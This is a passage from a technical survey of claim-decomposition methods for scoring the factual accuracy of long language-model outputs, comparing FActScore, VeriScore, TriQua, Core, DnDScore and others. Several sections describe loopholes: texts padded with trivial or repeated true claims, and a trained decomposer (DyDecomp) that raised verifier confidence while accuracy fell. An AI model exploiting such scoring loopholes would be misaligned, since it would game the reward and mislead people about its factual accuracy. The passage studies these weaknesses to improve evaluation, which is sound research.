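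Real decompositions combine both effects. The sentence about Nash says he showed a talent for mathematics early on and took bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. Wanner and colleagues print the claims each method drew from it. The table below introduces one hypothetical error into those lists, first in the year and then in the institution, and assumes a perfect verifier.

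| Decomposition | Claims | Score if the year is wrong | Score if the institution is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 4 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 8/9 = 89% | 6/9 = 67% |
| R-ND | 9 | 6/9 = 67% | 8/9 = 89% |
| By hand | 12 | 10/12 = 83% | 10/12 = 83% |

The two methods with nine claims penalize different errors more heavily. FActScore's claims add detail step by step, so the institution appears in three of the degree claims and the year only in the last. R-ND happens to mention the year three times and the link to the institution once. In both cases, the penalty depends on how often the decomposer repeated a detail, not on how serious the mistake is.

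A designer could stop the decomposer from setting the weights by scoring each sentence separately and weighting all sentences equally. The writer would then control the weights by choosing where sentences end, and could raise the score by putting each safe fact in its own short sentence.

### Partial credit for a claim with qualifiers

TriQua keeps a claim's date and other conditions attached to it but scores them separately. Its decomposer, a prompted language model, writes each fact as a base triple with any number of qualifiers. A qualifier gives the time, place, condition, cause, source or similar context for the base triple. It may not modify another qualifier, and a general property of the subject or object should become its own triple.

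The decomposer processes long texts in chunks, each with the previous chunk as context. The search query combines the base triple with its qualifiers, so the evidence should match the conditions too. The verifier then checks whether the evidence supports the whole fact and, if not, lists the components that failed.

Scoring uses a smaller unit than checking. Each base triple counts as one fact unit and each qualifier as another, so a fact with m qualifiers has m + 1 units. A program matches the failed components to the units by their wording. The final score is the fraction of units that are supported, after merging duplicates.

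Suppose only the year in the France text is wrong. VeriScore splits the text into two claims and gives it 1/2, because the location claim passes and the whole population claim fails. TriQua splits it into four units: the location, the population, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. Only the year fails, so the score is 3/4.

RefChecker's four triples would also give 3/4 if the verifier judged each one as intended. But its population triple has no date, so a verifier given only that triple has to guess the year of the figure. TriQua's advantage here is that the verifier has the context when it checks the claim.

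Partial credit can understate a serious error. If the text had the right year but the wrong population, the base triple would fail, but the two qualifiers could still pass. The score would again be 3/4, although most readers would consider a wrong population the more serious error. A false statement with many correct qualifiers can therefore get most of its credit unless the verifier rejects the qualifiers along with the triple they describe. A mismatch between a figure and its year is also ambiguous, since either could be wrong. A verifier that listed both as errors would lower the score to 2/4.

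Duplicates arise because TriQua sometimes repeats context. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions there. TriQua may produce one fact for each competition and attach the club to both. That makes four units for three pieces of information, so TriQua counts the club once. If only the club were wrong, the score would be 2/3 instead of 2/4.

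### How TriQua compares with VeriScore and RefChecker

Liu and colleagues' main test compared each method's scores with human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies. VeriScore's average error was about 0.09. With the same five models and Wikipedia articles, TriQua's error was between 0.079 and 0.085, and RefChecker's was between 0.085 and 0.101. TriQua had the smallest error with every model.

RefChecker ranked the biographies at least as well as TriQua. Its rank correlation with the human scores was higher with three of the five models, such as 0.891 against 0.878 with the smallest Qwen3.5 model. With that model, its ordinary correlation was also higher, at 0.901 against 0.892. These gaps are small for 157 texts, and so are most of TriQua's leads. On this evidence, a user who only wants to rank texts has little reason to prefer qualifiers to plain triples.

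Liu and colleagues also tested TriQua without partial credit, so that each fact passed or failed together with all its qualifiers. The average error rose to between 0.092 and 0.101, slightly worse than VeriScore's. When they left duplicates unmerged instead, it rose only to between 0.082 and 0.088. Most of TriQua's advantage therefore comes from giving credit for smaller units than a whole fact with its qualifiers.

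This result is partly due to how the human scores are defined. Each score is the share of atomic facts that are supported, which favors metrics with small units over metrics with large ones. The comparison shows which system best reproduces a score based on small facts, but not whether small facts are the right basis for a score.

Biographies also suit triples unusually well. On 200 GPT-4 answers to broader questions, RefChecker extracted 5,198 triples, about half as many facts as VeriScore (10,686) or TriQua (10,032). A judge model rated 93% of RefChecker's triples as following from the text, compared with 97% of VeriScore's claims and 99% of TriQua's facts. About 39% of TriQua's facts had at least one qualifier, so TriQua often used its extra structure.

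### Removing repetition and trivial facts

A writer can still fill a whole text with safe statements even if duplicates within each sentence are merged. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter between the decomposer and the verifier that keeps only unique and informative claims. The filter works with any decomposer.

To remove overlap, Core never keeps two claims when one follows from the other. It also requires a set share of the claims it keeps to follow from the text they came from. Among the lists that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the highest total weight, using integer programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices.

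The weights determine the size of the surviving claims. With equal weights, Core keeps as many claims as possible and so prefers the finest split. Jiang and colleagues therefore weight each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only truisms about the topic, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes":

weight of claim c = −log P(c | truisms)

Core gets the probability P of each claim from a model trained to estimate probabilities from text. A claim that follows from a truism gets almost no weight, and Core dropped such claims in the experiments. When a broad claim overlaps with two narrower ones, Core keeps the broad one if its probability is lower than the product of the other two probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a writer who says that a coin landed both heads and tails. The statement always scores one half if it is split into two claims,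 because one of them must be true, but it scores zero if it is kept as one claim.

To test the Core filter, researchers trained two small models to imitate bad biographies, some full of obvious statements and others repeating easy facts. The table shows the factual precision, with and without Core, of texts by Mistral-7B, the stronger of the two models.

| Texts and scoring method | Ordinary texts | Obvious statements | Repetition |
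|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Biographies, FActScore with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Medical answers, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Medical answers, SAFE with Core | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Without Core, the worst biographies beat the ordinary ones by 24 to 29 points. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with obvious statements, but only 0.7% once Core filtered them out. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added sentences from the trained models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted texts scored higher than the originals under plain FActScore, but never with Core.

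The experiment shows that factual precision has a loophole. It doesn't show whether a model trained on factual precision would learn to exploit it, because these models learned from examples of bad writing, not from the score.

Core also reintroduces the problem of coarse claims. When a decomposer produces a chain in which each claim adds a detail to the one before, Core tends to keep only the most detailed claim. For FActScore's nested claims about Michael Collins, this sensibly replaces five credits with one. But if the last detail is wrong, the chain scores 0/1 instead of 4/5. TriQua would divide the same statement into a base triple and qualifiers, and remove only the credit for the wrong detail. However, TriQua does not prevent a report from earning credit for many true but obvious triples.

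### Matching claim size to the verifier

The size of a claim also affects how often the verifier is right. Lu and colleagues measured size by "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They built claims of up to 16 facts by repeatedly joining pairs of atomic facts from Min and colleagues' data, and gave them to several small verifiers.

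Each verifier's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", had a correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy. No fixed prompt for splitting text could suit every verifier, because they were most confident at different claim sizes. With retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about pairs, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking about groups of four.

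Lu and colleagues then trained a small network, DyDecomp, to decide whether to split a claim in two. Its reward was the rise in the verifier's confidence after a split. The abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 0.12 across verifiers and datasets, but the paper's results show this gain only for claims from Perplexity's system.

The paper describes the accuracy gains on ChatGPT's claims as negligible, but its results seem to show a drop. DyDecomp's accuracy averaged 0.63 over the six tests with claims of two or four facts, compared with 0.75 for FActScore's prompt. The network had learned to raise the verifier's confidence, which averaged 0.68 compared with 0.63 for FActScore's prompt, even though more of the verifier's answers were wrong.

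*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found a similar danger in February 2026. When its 8-billion-parameter decomposer was trained only on output format and on how well the verifier's verdicts matched human labels, it began to produce coarse claims. On single sentences from biographies, the average number of claims fell from 2.0 to 1.5, and macro-F1, the accuracy measure, rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On a set of questions outside the training data, macro-F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Adding a claim-quality checklist and a first round of training on a larger model's examples recovered most of that loss.

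The same paper compares prompts of different granularity. On the single sentences, FActScore's prompt produced 10.8 claims per sentence and scored 65.7, while VeriScore's produced 2.5 and scored 71.6. DyDecomp, which used different models, produced 1.6 and scored 67.3. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, DyDecomp identified only 8% of the unsupported answers. Searching for a claim that contains many facts is less likely to turn up evidence against one of them.

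A middle size thus looks best, but this test penalizes fine splitting more than factual precision does, because a sentence passed only if all its claims did. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other. A true sentence then passes 88% of the time if it is split into 2.5 claims on average, and 57% of the time with 10.8. Under factual precision, the expected score is 95% in both cases. Advice about claim size from tests that require every claim to pass may therefore not apply to a reward based on S/T.

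### Whether strong verifiers still need splitting

Splitting originally made the verifier's job easier, but it helps stronger verifiers less. Liu and colleagues tested several systems on ClearFacts, a set of short claims paired with evidence. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, checking the unsplit claim directly scored 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With a smaller model, the lead over TriQua grew to four points. Here too, a claim was rejected if any of its parts was rejected, and TriQua lost points mainly by rejecting claims that the benchmark labeled as supported.

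The MedSNIP study tested larger units on medical answers of about 240 words. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims into 2,524 snippets, and six models judged both versions without retrieved evidence. All six were better at finding false statements, measured by F1, when given the human-made snippets, and the gain was significant for the four strongest. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 0.32 to 0.43. Both scores are low, so the choice of unit doesn't come close to solving the problem.

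When a model made the snippets, the benefit depended on the verifier. GPT-5.4 verified snippets it had made by grouping atomic claims just as well as it verified the human-made ones. Four of the other five models did worse with model-made snippets than with atomic claims, and Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.32 to 0.24.

Snippets also have clearer wording than the atomic claims, which could explain the gain by itself. To check this, Iqbal and colleagues reworded the atomic claims in the same way without grouping them. Where the annotators had merged claims, better wording accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. Part of the rest may be arithmetic, because merging true claims makes false statements a larger share of the list, which tends to raise F1. With GPT-5.4, grouping brought no gain on short claims of about 11 words, because there was almost nothing to group.

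*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such mixed results. It hypothesizes that splitting helps only if each small claim has matching evidence and a reliable verdict. If either is missing, errors on the small claims spread to the overall verdict.

Small units remain useful even with strong verifiers, because a single verdict on a long report, even a perfect one, gives a training system no partial credit. But the verifier can read more text than the unit being scored. TriQua already works this way within a single fact. Iqbal and colleagues tried a broader version, in which the verifier judged one unit at a time but could also see the question and the full answer. In that setup, atomic claims sometimes matched or beat snippets with weaker models.

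## Context lost when a claim is taken out of its text

A sentence gets part of its meaning from the text around it, so a verifier with access to the full answer has an advantage. A decomposer that copies out only one piece of a sentence can lose that meaning. The table uses invented sentences about a bridge to show what can be lost.

| What is lost | In the text | The claim on its own |
|---|---|---|
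| Who a pronoun refers to | Berg trained in Oslo. She designed the bridge. | She designed the bridge. |
| Which person of that name | Eva Berg, the engineer, designed the bridge. | Eva Berg designed the bridge. |
| Date | In 2019, the bridge carried 12,000 vehicles a day. | The bridge carried 12,000 vehicles a day. |
| Condition | If the county finds the money, the bridge will get a second deck. | The bridge will get a second deck. |
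| Hedge | The cables may be corroding. | The cables are corroding. |
| Who said it | The builder says the bridge is safe. | The bridge is safe. |
| Link between claims | The bridge closed because a cable snapped. | The bridge closed. A cable snapped. |

Only the first loss is obvious from the claim itself. The other claims read as complete sentences, so a verifier will check them with no sign that anything is missing, and its verdict can be badly wrong. For example, the sentence about the builder is true if the builder said so, even if the bridge is about to collapse.

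Current pipelines try to restore some of the lost context. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-step prompt on answers to questions about Japanese online misinformation. The prompt has the model split each sentence, replace pronouns and partial names, restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison, add what the claim presupposes, and revise the result until it is concrete enough to check. No known rule guarantees that such a procedure works. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed under which splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth.

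### Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, gave the definition that later work builds on. Take a sentence s and its context c, meaning the sentences before it. A rewritten sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret s′ with no context.
2. The truth-conditional meaning of s′ without context is the same as that of s in c.

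A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what would have to be the case for it to be true. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup and hears that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite of that reply has to name the team and the tournament. It doesn't have to preserve the answer, that Croatia has never won, because the listener infers this from the reply. Linguists call such an inference an implicature, and the definition excludes it by design.

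The definition also doesn't require the rewritten sentence to state the time and place of writing. The sentence can keep "thus far", for example, even though the meaning of that phrase depends on the date of writing. This is reasonable for a reader who opens the page today, but a fact-checker may compare the sentence with sources from other years.

Choi and colleagues had annotators edit Wikipedia sentences to stand alone, for example by replacing a pronoun, completing a name or adding "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". Annotators could also delete connecting words like "therefore", which makes a sentence read better alone but removes its link to the preceding text. Of the 11,290 sentences in the training set, 60% needed edits, 31% already stood alone, and annotators judged the other 9% too dependent on their context to rewrite this way.

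Those sentences were easier than most to rewrite so that they make sense on their own. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot study in which news and literary texts proved much harder, and they found technical articles harder than those on popular subjects. A research report that builds an argument over several paragraphs probably has more sentences that can't be understood alone after only small edits.

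A rewritten sentence that suits a reader can leave out context that a fact-check needs. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) says attribution and comparison relations may not be worth adding back, because people prefer a rewritten sentence that stays close to the original. But the verdict of a fact-check can depend on who the speaker is.

### How much context to add

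Gunjal and Durrett proposed "molecular facts" as a compromise between atomic claims with too little context and claims with too much. A molecular fact has to meet two criteria. The first, decontextuality, is Choi and colleagues' definition, applied more strictly. If several people are named Ann Jansson, replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson could seem to support the claim. The rewrite should say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

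The second criterion, minimality, limits the additions. Let M be the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and E(m) the set of documents that fully support rewrite m. The best rewrite is the one that the most documents support:

m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M

Adding Jansson's birth date and club would also identify her, but few pages about her achievements mention both. Similarly, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", as long as it is specific enough to identify him. No system can count every supporting document, so in practice the formula is a guide to wording.

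Their method makes two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's main subject and checks, from its own knowledge, whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail to tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. In the second, the model uses that choice and the full response to rewrite the claim. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous.

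In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) object that the first call relies on the model's world knowledge rather than the text, and that the method always forces a resolution. Their extractor, Claimify, checks whether readers of the question and nearby sentences would agree on one interpretation. If they wouldn't, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. When it adds inferred context, it puts it in square brackets. Discarding avoids a guess, but it also removes the sentence from both S and T, so the writer is not penalized for being vague.

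Adding too much context can make correct claims fail. Suppose a decomposer expands the name in every claim from the Arvik report to "the €90 million Arvik bridge". The cost is wrong, so the correct claims about the opening year and the traffic now fail too, and the score drops from 2/4 to 0/4. The score also doesn't show that one figure caused two of the four failures. Even a true addition makes a claim harder to support, since the evidence must confirm the addition as well.

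Gunjal and Durrett measured how often adding context to a claim could make it fail a check that it would otherwise pass. They took 812 claims based on ChatGPT answers and rewrote them with SAFE's revision prompt and with a simpler prompt. When a rewrite contained a second fact from the answer, they generated an article that supported everything in the answer except that fact, then counted the cases where the original claim passed and the rewrite failed. Excluding additions that the claim needed, 1.7% of claims had a harmful addition with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simpler one. In a text with 40 claims, that is on average less than one claim with SAFE's prompt and about four with the simpler one. They did not run this test on their own method.

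To test the opposite problem, too little context, they used 726 human-labeled claims from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024), a study of biographies of people who share names. The verifier compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counted as accurate only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page. The last two columns give shares of all 726 claims.

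| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| SAFE's revision | 9.9 | 73.4% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Every kind of rewriting raised accuracy, and the simple prompt did slightly better than the molecular method. But most of the gain came from finding the right person's page for claims that would have passed anyway, and a reward based on S/T does not depend on which page supported a claim. The last two columns add up to the share of wrong verdicts, which is 14.2% for atomic claims and 14.6% for molecular ones. The extra context changed the direction of the errors but hardly changed their number. Factual precision would come out 10.6 points too high with atomic claims (12.4 minus 1.8)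 but only 5.0 points too high with molecular claims, because more of the molecular errors cancel.

The case for the molecular method over the simple prompt rests on a human review of 25 claims. Reviewers judged 52% of the molecular rewrites both clear and minimal, compared with 24% of SAFE's and 16% of the simple prompt's. SAFE's failed rewrites were all still ambiguous, while the simple prompt more often added too much information.

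VeriScore tends to add too much context rather than too little. Liu and colleagues compared three systems on biographies and on answers to broader questions. On both, two judge models rated between 97% and 99% of VeriScore's claims as self-contained, the highest rates of the three. But when Liu and colleagues read the claims themselves, they found that VeriScore sometimes added information not in the source text.

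### When missing context changes the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that asking people whether a claim "stands alone" is the wrong test. Their first example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a verifier might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject it, even though its source sentence was accurate. Their second example is the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency. Although the claim doesn't name the court, only one court fits the description.

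Under one test, context counts as missing only if adding it would change the verdict. For each claim C, a model writes a version C_max with as much context as possible. The system searches for evidence on C and C_max separately and compares the two verdicts. The evaluation covered claims that four methods extracted from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot, with evidence searches run on both Google and Bing.

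Depending on the method and search engine, 6.5% to 8.2% of claims were supported only in the short version, and 4.4% to 5.9% only in the full version (C_max). Using the short version therefore raised the share of supported claims by one to four percentage points, with the largest difference for VeriScore with Bing (8.2% against 4.4%). These figures probably overstate how much undeserved credit writers got, because C_max can fail when the search misses a harmless detail.

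Another 7.0% to 9.8% of claims had support in both their short and full versions, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. For example, a claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" could pass because of a page about a Miller who designs buildings, when the text meant Stephen Miller, the architect of an immigration policy. The score is right in such a case, but the evidence is about the wrong person.

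### Judging a claim together with its context

Another solution is to keep the claim short and show the verifier the context separately. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates the need for this with a false sentence that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. One atomic claim in it, "He was a director", is true. Rewriting that claim as "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" makes it false, so the verifier no longer tests the information the decomposer isolated.

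DnDScore gives the verifier the source passages, the short claim and its decontextualized form, but the verifier judges only whether the short claim is true. A single DnD prompt produces both versions of every claim. The study also tested splitting with the R-ND prompt and rewriting with the molecular method as separate steps, in either order. The texts were biographies generated by 12 language models, taken from Min and colleagues, and the same 7-billion-parameter verifier judged every version.

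| What the verifier judges | Context it also sees | Claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | none | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Atomic claims | original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Atomic claims | the same claim, rewritten | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| Claims rewritten after splitting | none | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences | none | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences | rewritten sentence | 45.5 | 61.5% |
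| DnD, short form | none | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| DnD, rewritten form | none | 36.0 | 47.7% |
| DnD, short form | rewritten form | 36.0 | 51.6% |

The lowest and highest scores for the same biographies are 28.5 points apart. In the earlier comparison of decomposition methods, all but the parser-based one scored within 2.3 points of each other. For this verifier, how context was handled affected the scores far more than the size of the claims did.

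When the verifier judged DnD's rewritten claims instead of the short ones, 16.3% of claims went from rejected to accepted and 3.3% went from accepted to rejected. The rewrite had replaced a pronoun in almost half of the newly accepted claims. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with Susan Sarandon's name, even though it already had passages about her. A stronger verifier might not need pronouns replaced, so the gap could be much smaller with current models.

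Providing the context separately can also keep a claim from being rejected because of a bad rewrite. For one Mexican wrestler, the rewrite added a different wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected the rewritten claim, but with DnDScore it accepted the short one, that he began his wrestling career. Context can also show that a claim is wrong. The verifier accepted the claim that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor when it was checked alone, since he did star in a sitcom, but rejected it once the context included the show's name.

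These examples are the main evidence that the new verdicts are better, but they don't establish that 61.5% is closer to the truth than 33.0%. Part of the increase could come from repetition, because splitting a rewritten sentence can turn the added context into extra claims. For example, two sentences in a row can each produce the claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker". Wanner and colleagues tested this with the Core filter, which removed almost half the claims behind the highest score but only lowered the score to 59.2%. The weak verifier might also have treated the context as evidence. When it was given the rewritten form, 16.5% of DnD's short claims went from rejected to accepted, and only 0.5% went from accepted to rejected.

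### True claims that form a false account

All of these methods still check one claim at a time. Chiang and Lee show how a text can pass such a check and still be false. They gave Llama-2-13B-chat retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer and the death year is that of a figure in American football, both named Dick Hanley. Each claim is supported by a page, but together they describe a person who never existed.

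Rewriting each claim doesn't reliably solve this. The text presents both dates as facts about one man, so a rewriter has no correct description to add and might add one that makes the claim true. To expose the error, it would have to write "The Dick Hanley born in 1936 died in 1970", which combines two facts in one claim.

Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore does this for whole groups of claims. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader without outside knowledge would think they are about the same individual. Each group gets the one Wikipedia entry that fits it best, and only that page counts as evidence. If group i has sᵢ claims that its own page supports, then

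D-FActScore = Σsᵢ / T

For the human evaluation, three annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models. The names came from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two open models. Llama mostly copied sentences from the retrieved pages, so its individual claims were accurate, but Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. All three models are several years old and every name was deliberately ambiguous, so we can't infer from the drops how often current models make this mistake. An automatic version of D-FActScore gave the same ranking but missed many of the errors, finding drops of only 2.4 points for ChatGPT and 8.9 for Llama.

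Citation recall, the share of sentences supported by their cited pages, has the same problem because it scores each sentence separately. A blended biography with accurate citations could therefore score 100%.

Claims can be connected by cause or order as well as by identity. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true but the "because" is false, and D-FActScore doesn't check it. A link can also be implied. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and chose to end their relationship. Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them, though both halves are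 true. Even a rewrite that fully meets Choi and colleagues' definition may drop this order, because it is an implicature.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark from such errors. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, had GPT-4o mini list the events in each, and shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary in the shuffled order and was told to present each event as happening after the previous ones. In their main example, Mike was violent, and then Amy left him and went out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

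The benchmark measures the degree of shuffling by counting inversions, meaning pairs of events in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n − 1)/2), for n events

It ranges from 0.80–0.90 in the easiest set to 0.05–0.15 in the hardest. Zheng and colleagues scored each detector by AUC-ROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

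| Detector | Easiest set | Hardest set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, which reads the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. A newer model would probably improve the whole-summary judge, since GPT-4o mini was small even in 2024. It would help FActScore much less, because nearly every claim FActScore checks here is true.

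DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It divides the claims into events and descriptions, and checks each claim against the source. It then puts the correct events into two orders, one based on the source and one on the summary, and calculates the shuffle degree between them. With S_E and S_D for the supported shares of events and descriptions, S_EO for one minus the shuffle degree, and α for the share of all claims that are events,

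DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Suppose a text has four events and one description, all correct. Its factual precision is 100%. If two neighboring events are swapped, one of the six event pairs is in the wrong order, so S_EO is 5/6 and DoveScore is 0.87. If the order is fully reversed, DoveScore is 0.20.

This is a clear improvement on FActScore with the same underlying model, but it is only one point better than asking that model about the whole summary, and slightly worse on the hardest set. The formula also counts all inversions equally, so swapping the violence and the outing is penalized as much as swapping two meals. It also can't detect a false causal link between events that are in the right order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects more broadly that such methods remain lists of atomic facts with one added dimension.

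A text whose claims are accurate and well ordered can still mislead by leaving something out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, notes that losing caveats, counterevidence or conditions can make the remaining facts misleading. A claim list has no entry for an omitted caveat, so the omission cannot lower factual precision.

### Which context errors favor the writer

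The Arvik report scores 2/4 or 1/4, depending on whether the verifier accepts a 2019 traffic figure as support for a claim in the present tense. Choi and colleagues' definition leaves the tense unchanged, so the verifier has to decide. If the decomposer adds the implied date, as in "As of 2026, the Arvik bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day", the claim fails and the report scores 1/4. A claim rewritten with "In 2019" would pass, but it would credit the writer with a date that the report doesn't give.

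Logic gives the direction of most context errors. If the full statement implies the short claim, the short claim is weaker and can only be easier to support. If the short claim says more than the text did, it is harder to support. With a perfect verifier and the same evidence for both versions, the errors therefore affect the score as follows:

| Context error | Resulting claim | Effect on the score, if any |
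|---|---|---|
| Drops the date of an event or the identity of a person | Weaker | Too high |
| Drops a cause or the order of events | Weaker | Too high |
| Drops a hedge, a condition or a limit on a general statement | Stronger | Too low |
| Adds a detail that the claim doesn't need | Stronger | Too low |
| Drops who said something | Different | Either |

Removing a limit can make a claim too strong, as when "All taxes must be paid by April 15" appears without "in the US". Removing a date can instead make a claim weaker, as when the claim that the bridge once carried 12,000 vehicles a day omits the year. Removing the speaker can lead to errors in either direction, because a remark doesn't imply that a particular person made it, or the reverse. A writer loses credit for correctly reporting a false remark and gains credit for attributing a true one to the wrong person.

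A full claim with good evidence should still be supported when it is made weaker. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, however, 4.4% to 5.9% of claims lost support because the shorter search query found different pages. Leftover pronouns also mostly counted against the writer in the DnDScore experiment, even though the verifier had the right page.

If these errors carried over into a reward, a writer would lose credit for careful hedges and conditions, and could falsely claim that one true fact caused another without penalty. This is a prediction from the scoring rules. The experiments on lost context described here all scored finished texts and did not train a writer on the scores.

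## What to do with statements that cannot be checked

A decomposer can leave "The cables may be corroding" off the claim list to avoid turning it into a false certainty. Many systems leave out opinions too, but the amount they leave out varies widely. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran two of these systems on the same answers from Microsoft's Copilot, SAFE extracted claims from 99% of the sentences and VeriScore from 40%.

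### Uncheckable or only unchecked

The statements that such filters remove are of very different kinds. The table uses invented sentences about a bridge.

| Kind of statement | Example | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The money was not well spent. | No, unless the text names a standard, such as a budget |
| Advice | The county should build a second bridge. | No, though evidence can settle the facts behind it |
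| Prediction | Traffic will double by 2035. | Not yet |
| Hedged statement | The cables may be corroding. | Partly, depending on what "may" commits the writer to |
| Writer's own inference | Traffic has therefore tripled since 2014. | Yes, if the conclusion is factual |
| Connecting phrase | The bridge has had several effects: | Usually, but the list that follows makes the same point in detail |
| Sentence with two readings | Berg told Lund that she had approved the design. | Yes, once it is clear who "she" is |
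| Claim with no evidence found | No other crossing in the county carries more vehicles. | Yes |

Only opinions and advice are uncheckable in principle. In a research report, the writer's own inferences need the most care because much of the report's value lies in them. If one source gives the traffic for 2014 and another the traffic for 2019, the claim that traffic tripled may not appear on any page, but a verifier with both figures can check it by division. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines for annotators list interpretations among the unverifiable statements. That is right for their example, a remark that someone's career highlights the importance of mentorship, but not for the claim that traffic tripled.

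When a search finds nothing, the problem may lie in the evidence and not in the claim. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, took 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers and had two language models label them twice, with a person settling disagreements. Judged from the paper alone, 359 claims came out as "Not Determined". Judged from the discussion between the paper's authors and its reviewers, only 84 did. The claims were the same both times. (The discussion shows what the authors conceded, which isn't always what is true.)

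Claims can be hard to settle even when the evidence is available. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims from the same research abstracts, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task.

### Whether people agree on what is checkable

Metropolitansky and Larson had three people, one of them an author of the paper, mark which of 6,490 sentences contained a checkable claim. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.44 and then 0.54 in two rounds of practice, but reached 0.72 in the main round. It was 0.86 for the 82% of main-round sentences where both annotators felt confident. People can thus learn to apply a shared rule, though these annotators did not start with one. The rule they learned is open to argument,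 since it classes "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as an opinion even though productivity data would be evidence for or against it.

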